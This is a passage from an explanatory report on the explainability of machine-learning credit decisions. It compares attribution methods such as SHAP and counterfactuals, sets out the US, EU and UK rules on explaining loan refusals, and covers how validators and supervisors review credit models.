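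Different attribution methods can also give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Bordt and colleagues trained boosted trees on census data to predict income and applied four attribution methods to the same individual. SHAP gave a large share to the first of the 12 inputs, while a method that derives attributions from counterfactuals gave the most weight to the ninth. These results can't be checked against a true answer, because a complicated function has no unique amount that each input contributed. Each method is based on different assumptions about what "contributed" means.

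García-Céspedes, Alias-Carrascosa and Moreno (2025), in *On Machine Learning models explainability in the banking sector*, compared two versions of SHAP on real credit risk data and got very similar results, even though some inputs were correlated. Their main criticism was that the explanation for one borrower depends on who else is in the portfolio. Agreement between two versions of one method is a weaker test than agreement between four methods, and both versions could share a fault.

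Correlated inputs are a problem for interventional SHAP. Suppose the lender records both monthly and annual income. No applicant earns $3,000 a month and $90,000 a year, but SHAP averages over such impossible combinations when it varies one input without the other. Günther and colleagues prove that in the extreme case where two inputs always move together, someone could change a model's output only for combinations that no applicant has, and so change the shares without changing any real decision. Schwartz and colleagues note a more common problem, that SHAP may give one of two correlated inputs a positive share and the other a negative one.

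#### When the lender chooses the explanation

How much this matters depends on who chooses the explanation method. Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, where everyone wants the most insightful explanation, from adversarial ones, where interests conflict. Debugging a model is cooperative, but a bank and an applicant who wants to contest a refusal are in an adversarial setting, since the bank would prefer that its decision couldn't be contested.

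In an adversarial setting, disagreement between methods lets the bank choose a favorable explanation without lying. It can choose the algorithm, its settings, the reference group, and to some degree the exact shape of the model. In the two-flag example, suppose flag A stands in for something the bank shouldn't consider. By counting all four versions of the application equally, the bank can report a LIME attribution of zero for flag A, even though removing the flag would have changed the outcome. An outside examiner who saw only the report would find nothing wrong with it.

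Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who tests the explanation can at best show that it is consistent with the decision. An examiner with enough access to do more could skip the explanation and test the model's decisions directly, much as Krishnan recommends for discrimination. Bordt and colleagues conclude that anyone unwilling to leave the bank this discretion should forbid black boxes in such settings and require interpretable or otherwise constrained models.

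Even with an interpretable model, the bank can choose which approved applicant to compare the declined one with. But anyone with the formula can work out what other comparisons would have shown, which isn't possible with an attribution from a model the bank doesn't disclose.

#### What one explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues ask what a person can validly conclude from a local explanation. They start with what the person already knows about the model, for instance that it is a decision tree. The prediction narrows down which trees it could be. They call an explanation informative if it also rules out some pattern of predictions for other applicants that the prediction left possible. The two-flag shares meet this weak requirement because they exclude the rule that only flag A counts.

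Even so, SHAP does not meet this standard for decision trees of unlimited depth. The shares for one applicant depend only on the average prediction and on the model's output at points that have at least one value in common with that applicant. A deep enough tree can isolate every other applicant in a tiny region that avoids those points and give each of them any prediction without changing the shares. The explanation therefore doesn't restrict how the model treats any finite group of other applicants, and adding explanations for finitely many more applicants doesn't help.

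SHAP becomes informative if the tree has a maximum depth. A tree with at most K tests in a row has at most 2ᴷ end points, so it can't treat everybody separately, and its output for one applicant constrains its output for others. Other methods also become informative when the model is restricted. For example, people can learn something about other cases from counterfactuals if the model's output can't change too abruptly.

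The positive result applies to real lenders in theory, because they limit the size of their trees, but not in practice. One can rewrite a boosted model as large as AlMarri and colleagues allowed as a single tree, but that tree could be hundreds of thousands of tests deep, and the proof guarantees that the explanation excludes anything only when there are more than 2ᴷ applicants. The negative result, meanwhile, concerns only what follows with certainty. A trained credit model is unlikely to isolate every applicant in a tiny region, and an analyst who has checked that it behaves smoothly can reasonably draw conclusions from SHAP. Günther and colleagues suggest supplying such information with the explanation, such as how stable the model is near the applicant.

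#### A test with known answers

Alonso and Carbó (2022), in *Accuracy of Explanations of Machine Learning Models for Credit Decisions*, tried to measure accuracy directly. They generated 250 artificial credit datasets in which they had set the importance of each input themselves. They then trained XGBoost and a neural network on each dataset and compared the true ranking of inputs with the rankings from SHAP and from permutation importance, a method that scrambles one input at a time and records how much worse the predictions become. A score of 1 means identical rankings:

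| Model and method | Whole ranking | Mostly the top ten inputs |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, SHAP | 0.897 | 0.663 |
| XGBoost, permutation importance | 0.861 | 0.564 |
| Neural network, SHAP | 0.840 | 0.558 |
| Neural network, permutation importance | 0.836 | 0.555 |

The first column makes both methods look more accurate than they are, because the two rankings contain the same inputs and must overlap completely by the end of the list, whatever the order. The second column is more relevant to lenders, who care about the main reasons, and its results varied widely. SHAP's score for XGBoost ranged from 0.337 on the worst dataset to 0.867 on the best. In one dataset with 76 inputs, SHAP ranked the most important input first but ranked the second and third most important 10th and 15th. In a shorter account, *Should we trust the credit decisions provided by machine learning models?* (2022), Alonso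 and Carbó judge the accuracy of both methods "reasonably high" given the difficulty of the task.

Alonso and Carbó's scores compare the explanation with how they built the data, so they don't quite measure faithfulness, which is whether an explanation matches what the model computed. If XGBoost failed to learn that an input mattered, a low SHAP ranking for that input would be correct, but the test would count it as an error. The neural networks predicted less accurately than XGBoost, with an average AUC of 0.831 against 0.881, which may explain some of their lower scores. The artificial inputs were also only weakly correlated, which makes them easier to rank with SHAP than the inputs in many real credit files. The test covers global rankings, so it can't show how often an individual applicant would get the wrong reason.

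### Where an approximation is enough

Much of this evidence does not rule out some uses of post-hoc methods, such as debugging. A developer who suspects a fault only needs explanations that are right often enough to suggest where to look. In the earlier example, a typing error turned a debt-to-income ratio of 40 into 400. Almost any attribution method would give debt an enormous share, and the developer would check the file and find the mistake. If the method pointed to the wrong input, the developer would lose an hour. Bordt and colleagues accept debugging as a legitimate use, and Günther and colleagues say that uninformative explanations may not be a big problem for debugging or exploring data.

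An internal auditor also has access to the model and wants to avoid being misled. If SHAP suggests that postcode drives many refusals, the auditor can change the postcodes, run the model again and see whether the decisions change. The auditor uses the attribution to choose what to test and relies on the rerun for evidence. An applicant who receives a refusal letter cannot run this test.

Post-hoc methods can help a lender replace its black box with an interpretable model. Schwartz and colleagues first train boosted trees on every input, then use SHAP to rank the inputs and train an explainable boosting machine on the top few. An error in the ranking does little harm, because the lender can measure the final model's accuracy and takes the reasons it gives applicants from that model's own curves.

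The other reply to Rudin is that a small gain in accuracy can be worth more to a lender than her argument might suggest. Suppose a lender makes 200,000 loans of $10,000 a year and loses half of each loan that defaults. If a better model lowers the default rate from 5.0% to 4.9%, the lender avoids 200 defaults and saves $1 million a year. Few people would notice the improvement in the model's AUC. Schwartz and colleagues also cite earlier findings by Alonso and Carbó that machine learning could reduce the capital regulators require by 12.4% to 17%. Some of the benefit of greater accuracy may go to borrowers whom a cruder model would have refused.

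This reply works only where the black box is more accurate. On the LendingClub data the additive model was more accurate, so the same arithmetic would favour it. On the Taiwanese data, a lender whose best readable model was logistic regression would lose a lot of accuracy by using it. Because the answer varies by portfolio, a lender can't settle it by citing either result. It can train an additive model and boosted trees on its own past loans, tune both with equal care and compare them on later loans. If the trees are more accurate, the additional defaults they avoid are the most the lender can claim as justification for giving applicants reasons they can't check.

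## What a declined borrower is owed

A US lender that declines an applicant must give specific reasons, whether it scores applications with a three-input formula or ten thousand decision trees. It does not have to show the applicant the model or choose one the applicant could read. Under the working definitions of the two terms, borrowers therefore have a right to some explainability but not to interpretability. EU law requires the reasons to convey more, but it doesn't entitle borrowers to a readable model either.

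### Specific reasons under Regulation B

In the US, a lender's duty to explain a denial comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the federal rules that implement it. A lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must send an adverse action notice that either states the reasons or tells the applicant how to get them. It must also send a similar notice to an existing customer whose account it closes or whose terms it worsens, unless it is making the same change for nearly everyone with that kind of account.

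The notice must give the principal reasons, and they must be specific. Under the regulation, as reproduced on the compliance site BankersOnline, a lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or meet its internal standards. A notice that said "Your score was −1.4, and we need −2.2 or lower" would be accurate but would not comply.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers the regulation, also publishes an official commentary. *Comment for 1002.9* requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender must disclose every factor that was a principal reason, even one with no obvious connection to credit, such as the age of a car. If a scoring system and then a loan officer assess the application, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. The commentary sets no fixed number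 of reasons, but notes that more than four are unlikely to help.

Regulation B requires a kind of faithfulness, because the lender must give the actual cause of the refusal, even when other reasons would sound respectable. When a typing error turned our applicant's debt-to-income ratio into 400, the lender could still point to the missed payment and the short credit history. A notice with only those two reasons would break the rules, because it would omit the factor that produced almost the whole score.

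It requires very little detail, though. A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Under the commentary, for example, a notice may give "length of residence" as the reason instead of "too short a period of residence". Our lender could write only "debt-to-income ratio". The applicant with the mistyped ratio would then know which factor counted against them but would not see the figure of 400, and might never suspect a mistake.

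### What the withdrawn circulars leave in place

The CFPB issued two circulars on how these rules apply to complex models. In the first, in 2022, it told lenders they owe the same notice even when they don't understand their algorithm well enough to explain it. The second, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), covers the bureau's sample forms, which include a checklist of common reasons. A lender may not pick the closest reason on the checklist if the real one is missing. According to the circular, if an algorithm rejects someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason, even if the lender believes the profession matters because of what it implies about future earnings. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where the customer shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender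 would have to give details such as the type of shop or the goods.

The bureau withdrew both circulars and dozens of other documents on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). It gave three reasons in its Federal Register notice (2025). The bureau now wants to issue guidance only where doing so is necessary and makes compliance less burdensome, it is reducing its enforcement, and it sees no strong interest in relying on guidance that was never binding. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

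The Act, the regulation and the official commentary still bind lenders. The circulars did not create the duty to give specific and accurate reasons, and the 2023 circular described itself as a statement of policy that imposed no legal requirements. The rule against ticking the closest reason on the sample form when it is not the actual reason also comes from the regulation, in its notes on the forms. Nothing in the provisions on reasons exempts complex models, so a lender that cannot work out why its model refused someone cannot lawfully complete the notice.

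Lenders no longer have the bureau's view of how specific a reason must be when the data are unusual. The examples about professions and shopping were interpretations of the word "specific", and a lender can now argue for a looser one with less fear of the bureau. Doing so would still be risky, because state attorneys general and other federal agencies also enforce these laws.

The bureau then amended Regulation B itself, in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. In *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the rule, lists adverse action notices among the parts left unchanged. The main change concerns discrimination. Previously, a neutral-looking practice could be unlawful if it disadvantaged a protected group without an adequate business justification. The amended regulation rejects that test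 and covers only intentional discrimination, including the deliberate use of a neutral factor as a proxy for a protected characteristic. A lawsuit in the federal court for the District of Columbia seeks to overturn the rule.

The amended regulation may make the reasons in a notice more important, because a gap in outcomes between groups is no longer enough for a claim. Lenders can still compare those outcomes, as Krishnan recommends, but borrowers would need evidence of intent. An odd factor in a refusal notice might be the first sign that a lender is using a proxy, and a notice that names the shops would be a much stronger clue than one that lists "purchasing history."

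### Two permitted comparisons, two different reasons

To find the principal reasons, a lender has to rank the factors by comparing the applicant with other people. The opening example showed that the main reason can change with the choice of approved applicant. Under Regulation B's commentary, a lender may compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average for everyone who applied, or with the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the passing mark. The principal reasons are the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average chosen. The lender may also use any other method that produces results substantially similar to those of either comparison.

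For our scorecard, the shortfall on a factor is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the group's average. For credit history, the sign is reversed because fewer years mean more risk. Suppose that, in a different pool from the one in the SHAP example, all applicants average a debt-to-income ratio of 36, 0.2 missed payments and eight years of history, and those who only just pass average 28, 0.9 and 4.2 respectively.

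| | Our applicant | All applicants | Excess log-odds | Marginal approvals | Excess log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income | 40 | 36 | 0.20 | 28 | 0.60 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.9 | 0.08 |
| Years of history | 2 | 8 | 0.60 | 4.2 | 0.22 |
| Score z | −1.4 | −2.84 | 1.44 | −2.30 | 0.90 |

When we compare our applicant with all applicants, the missed payment is the main reason for the refusal and debt is the least important. The two swap places when we compare our applicant with those who were only just approved, because most of them have also missed a payment and passed only because their debts are lower.

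If the lender gives two reasons, the first method produces "missed payments and length of credit history" and the second "debt-to-income ratio and length of credit history". The commentary approves both methods. The formula is the same in each case, and anyone at the lender can read it, so an interpretable model does not settle which reasons the applicant receives. With three inputs the lender could avoid the problem by listing them all, but with 30 inputs and room for four reasons, the choice of group could determine most of the notice.

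Comparing an applicant with the first group shows what is unusual about them, while comparing them with the second shows what kept them from passing. The second comparison seems more useful to somebody who hopes to reapply. But the regulation lets the lender choose, and the lender might prefer whichever reasons are less likely to provoke a complaint. A lender could reduce suspicion of this by choosing one method in advance and using it for everyone.

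The commentary's two methods also assume that each factor has its own score, as in a scorecard or an additive model. Boosted trees have no such scores, so the lender would have to estimate them with a method such as SHAP. It is hard to see how the lender could then show that the results are "substantially similar" to those of a calculation it cannot perform on its model.

### What would have changed the decision

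A counterfactual explanation needs no comparison group. In the opening example, the lender would have approved our applicant with a debt-to-income ratio of 24, no missed payment or ten years of history. Those figures come from dividing 0.8, the amount by which z has to fall, by each weight: 0.8 / 0.05 is 16 points of debt, 0.8 / 0.8 is one payment, and 0.8 / 0.1 is eight years. Combinations work too. With four years of history and a ratio of 28, for instance, z is again −2.2. Since there are endless combinations, a program that generates counterfactuals usually looks for the smallest change. If x is the real application and x′ an altered one, it looks for the x′ that

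minimises d(x, x′), subject to z(x′) ≤ −2.2,

where d measures the distance between the two applications.

Which change is smallest depends on how d compares percentage points, payments and years. If every unit counts the same, removing one missed payment is the smallest of the three changes above and a 16-point cut in debt is the largest. If the program divides each change by how much that input typically varies between applicants, say 12 points, 0.6 payments and five years, the changes become 1.33, 1.67 and 1.6, and the cut in debt is the smallest. The lender still has to choose between statements, but now they are all true of the model, and anyone who can run the model can check them.

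Neither distance reflects what the applicant can change. The applicant can remove the missed payment only if the record is wrong, in which case correcting it would be the quickest route to approval. Reaching ten years of history would take another eight years. The remaining option is to lower the ratio of debt payments to income. With an income of $4,000 a month, the applicant would have to cut debt payments from $1,600 to $960, or raise income to about $6,670. Both are difficult but possible. The applicant could also wait two years and cut payments only to $1,120, since each extra year of history offsets two percentage points of that ratio.

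This is a reason to worry about the comparison with all applicants. Debt came last in that ranking, so a lender that gave only two reasons would omit the only factor the applicant could do much about. The notice would be accurate and lawful, but of little use to someone who wanted to apply again.

Meeting the target in a counterfactual doesn't guarantee approval. A ratio of 24 would have been enough under the current rules, but the lender may change them before the applicant returns. If it lowered its limit from 10% to 9%, the applicant would need a ratio below 22. A ratio below the target can also be refused if the lender uses boosted trees without a monotonicity constraint on debt. The lender could truthfully tell an applicant that 24 would have been enough and then refuse someone with the same record and a ratio of 22.

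Regulation B doesn't require lenders to provide any of this. In the EU, a dispute over a phone contract has moved the law closer to requiring it.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, by failing to give the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the decision, or at least by failing to give sufficient reasons why it could not. The ruling was final, but the court that had to enforce it was unsure what the company must hand over, so it asked the EU's top court.

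CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss legal commentary on the case, reports that the enforcing court in Vienna wanted the customer to receive the data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to the customer on each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The court also wanted a list of other people's scores under the same rule, from the six months before and after the customer's own.

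The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22 on 27 February 2025. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used, and how. The explanation must allow them to understand and challenge the decision.

An algorithm on its own fails this test because it is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. CDBF adds that a detailed description of every step would fail too. A bank that printed out all ten thousand of its trees would therefore not have explained its decision in the court's sense. The same is probably true of our scorecard's formula, which is concise but doesn't help a layperson challenge the refusal. So a lender could disclose an interpretable model in full and still not give the borrower what the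 law requires.

The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result. This is essentially a counterfactual explanation. CDBF considers it a good method and refers to a 2018 article by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, which discusses such explanations in connection with the GDPR. But the court offered the idea as an example, and one counterfactual would probably not be enough. "We would have approved you with a debt-to-income ratio of 24" doesn't reveal that the lender also used missed payments and credit history. A safer letter from our lender might read:

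"We based our estimate of whether you will repay on three facts about you. Your debt payments are 40% of your income, you have missed one payment, and your credit history is two years long. We would have approved the loan if your debt payments had been 24% of your income, if you had missed no payments, or if your history had been ten years long."

Under the judgment, a company that believes the information contains trade secrets must still give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on each side and decides how much the customer may see. A member state may not have a law that, as a rule, excludes access whenever a trade secret is at stake. Dun & Bradstreet was in much the same position as the data vendor with the secret score in the earlier test case. Such a vendor could still keep its formula from the applicant, but not from the authority or the court.

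The company must give an account that suits the particular person, but it may use any model that lets it do so. This duty is explainability in the working sense, although the court's phrase "how they have been used" resembles the "how" question that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues assign to interpretability. The standard is higher than Regulation B's. It is easier to meet with a scorecard than with a neural network that reads raw transactions, because somebody has to know which principles the model applied before they can describe them.

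### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU has since added a second right, in Article 86 of the *EU AI Act*. It covers decisions that a firm bases on output from a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, the firm must, on request, give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

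The duty falls on the firm that uses the system, so a declined borrower would ask the lender, not the company that supplied the score. The Article also covers decisions that aren't fully automated. If a loan officer looks at our scorecard's 19.8% and declines the applicant, the lender would have to explain what part the score played. CDBF expects that the Dun & Bradstreet ruling could help courts decide how much the explanation must contain.

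It is less clear when borrowers can use this right. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, and Article 86 has no separate date. According to the law firm Cooley, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) came into force on 27 July and postponed many of the high-risk rules. For systems listed in Annex III, the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III now apply from 2 December 2027. These sections contain the requirement that firms be able to interpret a system's output and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk.

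The amending law neither changes Article 86 nor delays it, so on paper the right has applied since 2 August 2026. A borrower could argue that the right already covers credit-scoring systems because they are on the Annex III list. A lender could reply that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rule applies, so the right does not yet cover any. The text supports both arguments, and until a court or regulator settles the matter, a borrower would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone before December 2027.

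Even after that, the right may not apply to every model. The amended Act covers high-risk systems that were in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that put a scorecard into service in 2025 and never significantly changed its design might owe no explanation under Article 86. The GDPR right from the Dun & Bradstreet case doesn't depend on this timetable, so it remains the firmer basis for requesting an explanation of an automated credit decision.

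### Whether an explanation helps people object

These laws assume that borrowers can use an explanation. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the University of Warwick, tested this with 8,860 British adults. Each participant was asked to imagine being five different credit applicants and to accept or challenge an algorithm's decision on each. Two decisions were correct, and three were wrongful refusals. Participants earned money for right answers.

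The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four kinds of explanation. The control group saw all the data available to the algorithm, including data it had not used, with the sources and the averages for past applicants. A second group saw only the features that the algorithm had considered, with their importance and the direction of their effect. A third group saw a combination of the two, limited to the features considered. The last group saw the same combination plus the exact decision rule, in the form "if X is greater than Y, then accept". Here are the results for three of the groups:

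| | Data only (control) | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged a refusal based on wrong data | 92% | 95% | 93% |
| Challenged a refusal that relied too much on one feature | 77% | 71% | 59% |
| Challenged a refusal that ignored relevant features | 51% | 36% | 31% |
| Identified the most important feature | 67% | 83% | 85% |
| Felt confident about challenging wrong decisions | 72% | 76% | 76% |

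People who saw the rule knew more than the control group about which factors affected the algorithm's decisions, and felt more confident, but they were much less likely to object when the algorithm's logic was bad. The explanations in the last two columns differ only in whether they include the rule. Adding it reduced challenges to the over-reliance error by 12 percentage points and did not change how people judged the correct decisions.

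Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see a rule check whether the lender followed it and stop asking whether the rule is sensible. That would explain the pattern, though they did not design the experiment to test this explanation. If they are right, making a model more interpretable to borrowers can make them worse at contesting it, at least when they have only a few minutes and no expert help. A debt adviser or a journalist given the same rule might do much better.

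The researchers counted a refusal as "wrong" if it conflicted with their own prediction of whether the applicant would miss a payment. In the over-reliance case, the algorithm refused someone because of recent debt collection accounts, although they earned £180,000 and were using 11% of their available credit. Accepting that refusal was not obviously foolish. The applicants were also imaginary, and someone refused a real loan may look harder for a mistake.

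Participants could check the facts only in the data error case. The algorithm's record showed a debt collection account that the applicant's profile did not, and more than nine in ten people in every group objected. They could spot the mismatch because the explanation included the recorded data. A US notice that only names a factor would not let an applicant make this comparison. Lenders could cheaply print the recorded value beside each reason, so that our applicant would read "debt-to-income ratio: 400%" and see at once that something was wrong.

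None of the four groups received a counterfactual explanation, so the experiment can't show whether the EU court's suggestion would work better. British lenders may have to test this themselves. The FCA has no specific requirement to explain AI, but under its Consumer Duty firms must, where appropriate, test whether their communications help customers make good decisions. Testing refusal letters only by asking people how confident they feel could lead a lender to choose a worse letter. In the experiment, people who saw the rule felt more confident than the control group but were worse at spotting bad decisions.

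## What validators, supervisors and portfolio managers need

A declined borrower gets a letter, while bank staff can spend weeks rerunning the model with different inputs. Staff also ask different questions from the borrower's. The CFA Institute's *Explainable AI in Finance* (2025), a report from the professional body for investment analysts, divides the audience for explanations into six groups: regulators and compliance officers, internal auditors, risk management teams, data scientists and developers, traders and portfolio managers, and retail customers. It recommends fitting explanations to each group's job and technical knowledge. For example, regulators need traceable documentation and measures of fairness, while traders want attributions they can take in at a glance.

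Some of these needs have little to do with explaining a model. According to the CFA Institute, risk teams depend on stress tests, but a bank can stress-test a model that nobody understands. The six groups also have no separate place for the loan officer, who has to act on an output without having built or checked the model. The table starts from the questions that five professional users ask:

| User | Question | Property needed | Evidence that would answer it |
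|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Is this odd output a fault in the data or the code? | Explainability of one output, which can be rough | An attribution that suggests a suspect, then a rerun with that input corrected |
| Validator | Is the model sound, and where will it fail? | Interpretability of the whole model, plus accuracy | The formula or curves, comparison with simpler models, results on later loans |
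| Supervisor | Do the bank's staff understand and control the model? | Interpretability to those staff | Validation reports, and staff predictions for cases the supervisor picks |
| Loan officer | Should I override this recommendation? | Explainability of one output | The recorded inputs, what counted for and against, and a warning about unusual values |
| Portfolio manager | What am I betting on, and what would make the model trade differently? | Both | The exposures of the holdings, and the model's output under altered market conditions |

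Developers are the easiest to satisfy, because they can confirm or reject a rough attribution within minutes. The other four need more.

### How a validator checks a credit model

Validators review models they did not build. American regulators call this work "effective challenge" and want the people who do it to have expertise, independence and enough standing in the bank to get a model changed. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with two other agencies in April 2026, divides validation into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring.

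The validator first checks conceptual soundness, or whether the design, assumptions and data make sense. For the scorecard, the validator can do this mostly by reading the formula. It adds 0.8 for every missed payment, so the validator can ask whether a sixth missed payment should count as much as the first. The trees have no such weights, so the validator has to study how their predictions change with the inputs. A common tool for this is the partial dependence plot. To make one, the validator sets missed payments to zero for every applicant in a sample, averages the model's predictions, then repeats this with one missed payment, two, and so on.

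Suppose one missed payment raises the average predicted default rate from 6% to 10% for the half of the sample with long credit histories, and lowers it from 10% to 6% for the half with short ones. The overall average is 8% with or without the missed payment, so the plot is flat and the trees seem not to use missed payments. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues mention a remedy, the individual conditional expectation plot, which draws a separate curve for each applicant and so shows the opposite effects in the two groups.

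The validator now has to find out why a missed payment would make someone with a short history look safer. Perhaps the lender used to approve such people only when a branch manager vouched for them, so the ones in its records were unusually reliable. If so, the pattern is real in the data but will mislead the lender about new applicants. Only someone who knows how the lender used to approve loans could explain the pattern in the plot.

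The validator can also benchmark the trees against the scorecard. If the two models disagree on 600 of 10,000 applications, the validator can read a sample of the 600 and judge which model's decisions are better supported.

Outcomes analysis compares predictions with what happened. Suppose the trees predicted an average default probability of 8% for the 1,000 riskiest approved loans, and 112 of them defaulted instead of the expected 80. If defaults were independent, the number would typically vary by about nine either way, so an excess of 32 would be far too large to be luck. But a recession makes many borrowers default at the same time, so the validator would also check whether it had been a bad year for all lenders.

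Post-hoc attributions can't help much in judging whether a prediction is right. SHAP divides any prediction among the model's inputs, so the attribution for a loan that the model badly misjudged looks as orderly as any other.

Attributions are more useful in ongoing monitoring. Defaults take months to appear, but staff can track inputs and attributions every day. If the debt-to-income ratio's average share of the score jumps from 0.1 to 0.7 within a month, a data supplier may have started reporting income after tax instead of before. A chart of the average ratio would show this too, but in a model with 300 inputs, many averages drift at once. Staff can use the attributions to judge which drifts are probably affecting decisions.

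A vendor's model is harder to validate because the bank may never receive the code, the data or the method. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies still treat understanding the model's design and development data as part of sound practice. If the vendor refuses to disclose them, the validator can still do most of the outcomes analysis and monitoring, but much less of the conceptual soundness check.

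### The American guidance of April 2026

The guidance, SR 26-2, replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk at American banks. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticize a bank solely for departing from it, but the agencies can still act against unsafe practices.

The agencies' document never uses the word "explainability" and uses "interpretability" only once, in the passage on conceptual soundness. That passage says that for some models, evaluating the underlying theory may be less practical than other assessments, "such as interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". The agencies don't define interpretability measures. The phrase could cover reading the curves of an additive model or running SHAP on a black box, which leaves the model as hard to follow as before.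 A bank could also use benchmarking instead.

The older American material was more explicit. A 2021 booklet in the examiners' handbook of the OCC, the national bank supervisor, defined explainability as the extent to which bank personnel reasonably understand an AI system's decision processes and outcomes. This covers both working definitions, but only for one audience, the bank's staff. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that when a model's conceptual soundness was hard to evaluate, the booklet called for a judgement on whether the model's level of explainability suited its use. A validator reviewing boosted trees has to make that judgement. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the new guidance, rescinded the booklet.

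SR 26-2 also excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions by itself. The agencies describe both as novel and rapidly evolving, and leave each bank to choose suitable controls. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that this leaves bankers to sort out many of their AI concerns on their own.

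In April the OCC said the agencies would ask for public comment "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including the excluded kinds. In May, the law firm Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) still described the request as forthcoming, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December.

In September, the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). On 4 November, the OCC published a framework for its own examiners, which is mainly about generative and agentic systems and sets no expectations for banks. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), explainability is one of several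 factors, such as reversibility and autonomy, that a bank could consider when it classifies a system's risk. The OCC suggests basing the classification on consequences rather than technical sophistication, since a simple agent that can move money may be more dangerous than an advanced model that only drafts memos.

### What other supervisors ask for

Supervisors elsewhere differ on who has to understand a model and what that person has to understand. Most of the wording below comes from the review by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues:

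| Source | Who should understand | What they should understand |
|---|---|---|
| OCC handbook (2021, now rescinded) | Bank personnel | Decision processes and outcomes |
| UK principles for banks (2023) | People who need a non-technical account | The model's workings |
| Canada's draft guideline E-23 (2023) | Relevant stakeholders | The model, and how it arrived at an outcome |
| United Arab Emirates standards (2022) | All stakeholders | The model's methodology |
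| Singapore's principles on AI and data use | Customers | Enough to query a decision, appeal or ask for a review |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | The firm using the system and the people overseeing it | What the output means |

The British, Canadian and Emirati wording is mostly about interpretability, in the sense of understanding how a model works, whichever word the supervisor uses. Singapore's principles are about customers, who need reasons for decisions. A bank operating in all four countries would therefore need more than one document. A technical account of the model's decision trees would be useless to a customer in Singapore, and a list of reasons for refusal would not show a Canadian examiner how the model works.

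Several of these texts are changing. Canada's supervisor published its final E-23 in September 2025, to take effect in May 2027, and Singapore's central bank proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025. The Singaporean authority's earlier review of banks' practices found no established methods for explaining the outputs of generative AI. British supervisors have so far kept their general principles, under which a lack of explainability is one source of a model's complexity. At roundtables in late 2025, firms broadly supported this approach and saw no immediate need for AI-specific rules, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). But they complained about how it works in practice. RegAlert's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026) lists traditional validation methods and cautious risk departments among the things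 slowing deployment, and reports calls for updated expectations on testing and outcomes.

Supervisors disagree most sharply about vendor models. The American guidance of 2011 let banks rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking when a vendor withheld information, and Japan's principles accept validation on the best information available. The Emirati standards are much stricter and require a firm to treat any third-party model it does not fully understand as unfit for purpose. Read literally, this rule would exclude nearly every commercial language model.

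### Where Dutch banks and supervisors disagreed

Banks can also misjudge what their supervisor wants to know. *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues, 2021) reports on 13 interviews with 21 employees of three large Dutch banks and two supervisory authorities. One of the four researchers worked at the Dutch central bank. The interviews covered consumer credit, credit risk models and money laundering detection. The researchers listed ten kinds of information an explanation could include, from the causes of a particular outcome to the names of the people accountable for the system. Supervisors said which kinds mattered for their work, and bank staff said which they thought mattered to supervisors.

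The supervisors wanted all ten kinds of information for all three uses. The banks gave five sets of ten answers, and 35 of the 50 matched the supervisors'. Every bank expected supervisors to ask about the principles and process behind a system's design. But three sets left out the reasons for a particular outcome, which is the working sense of explainability, and two left out the system's performance and accuracy.

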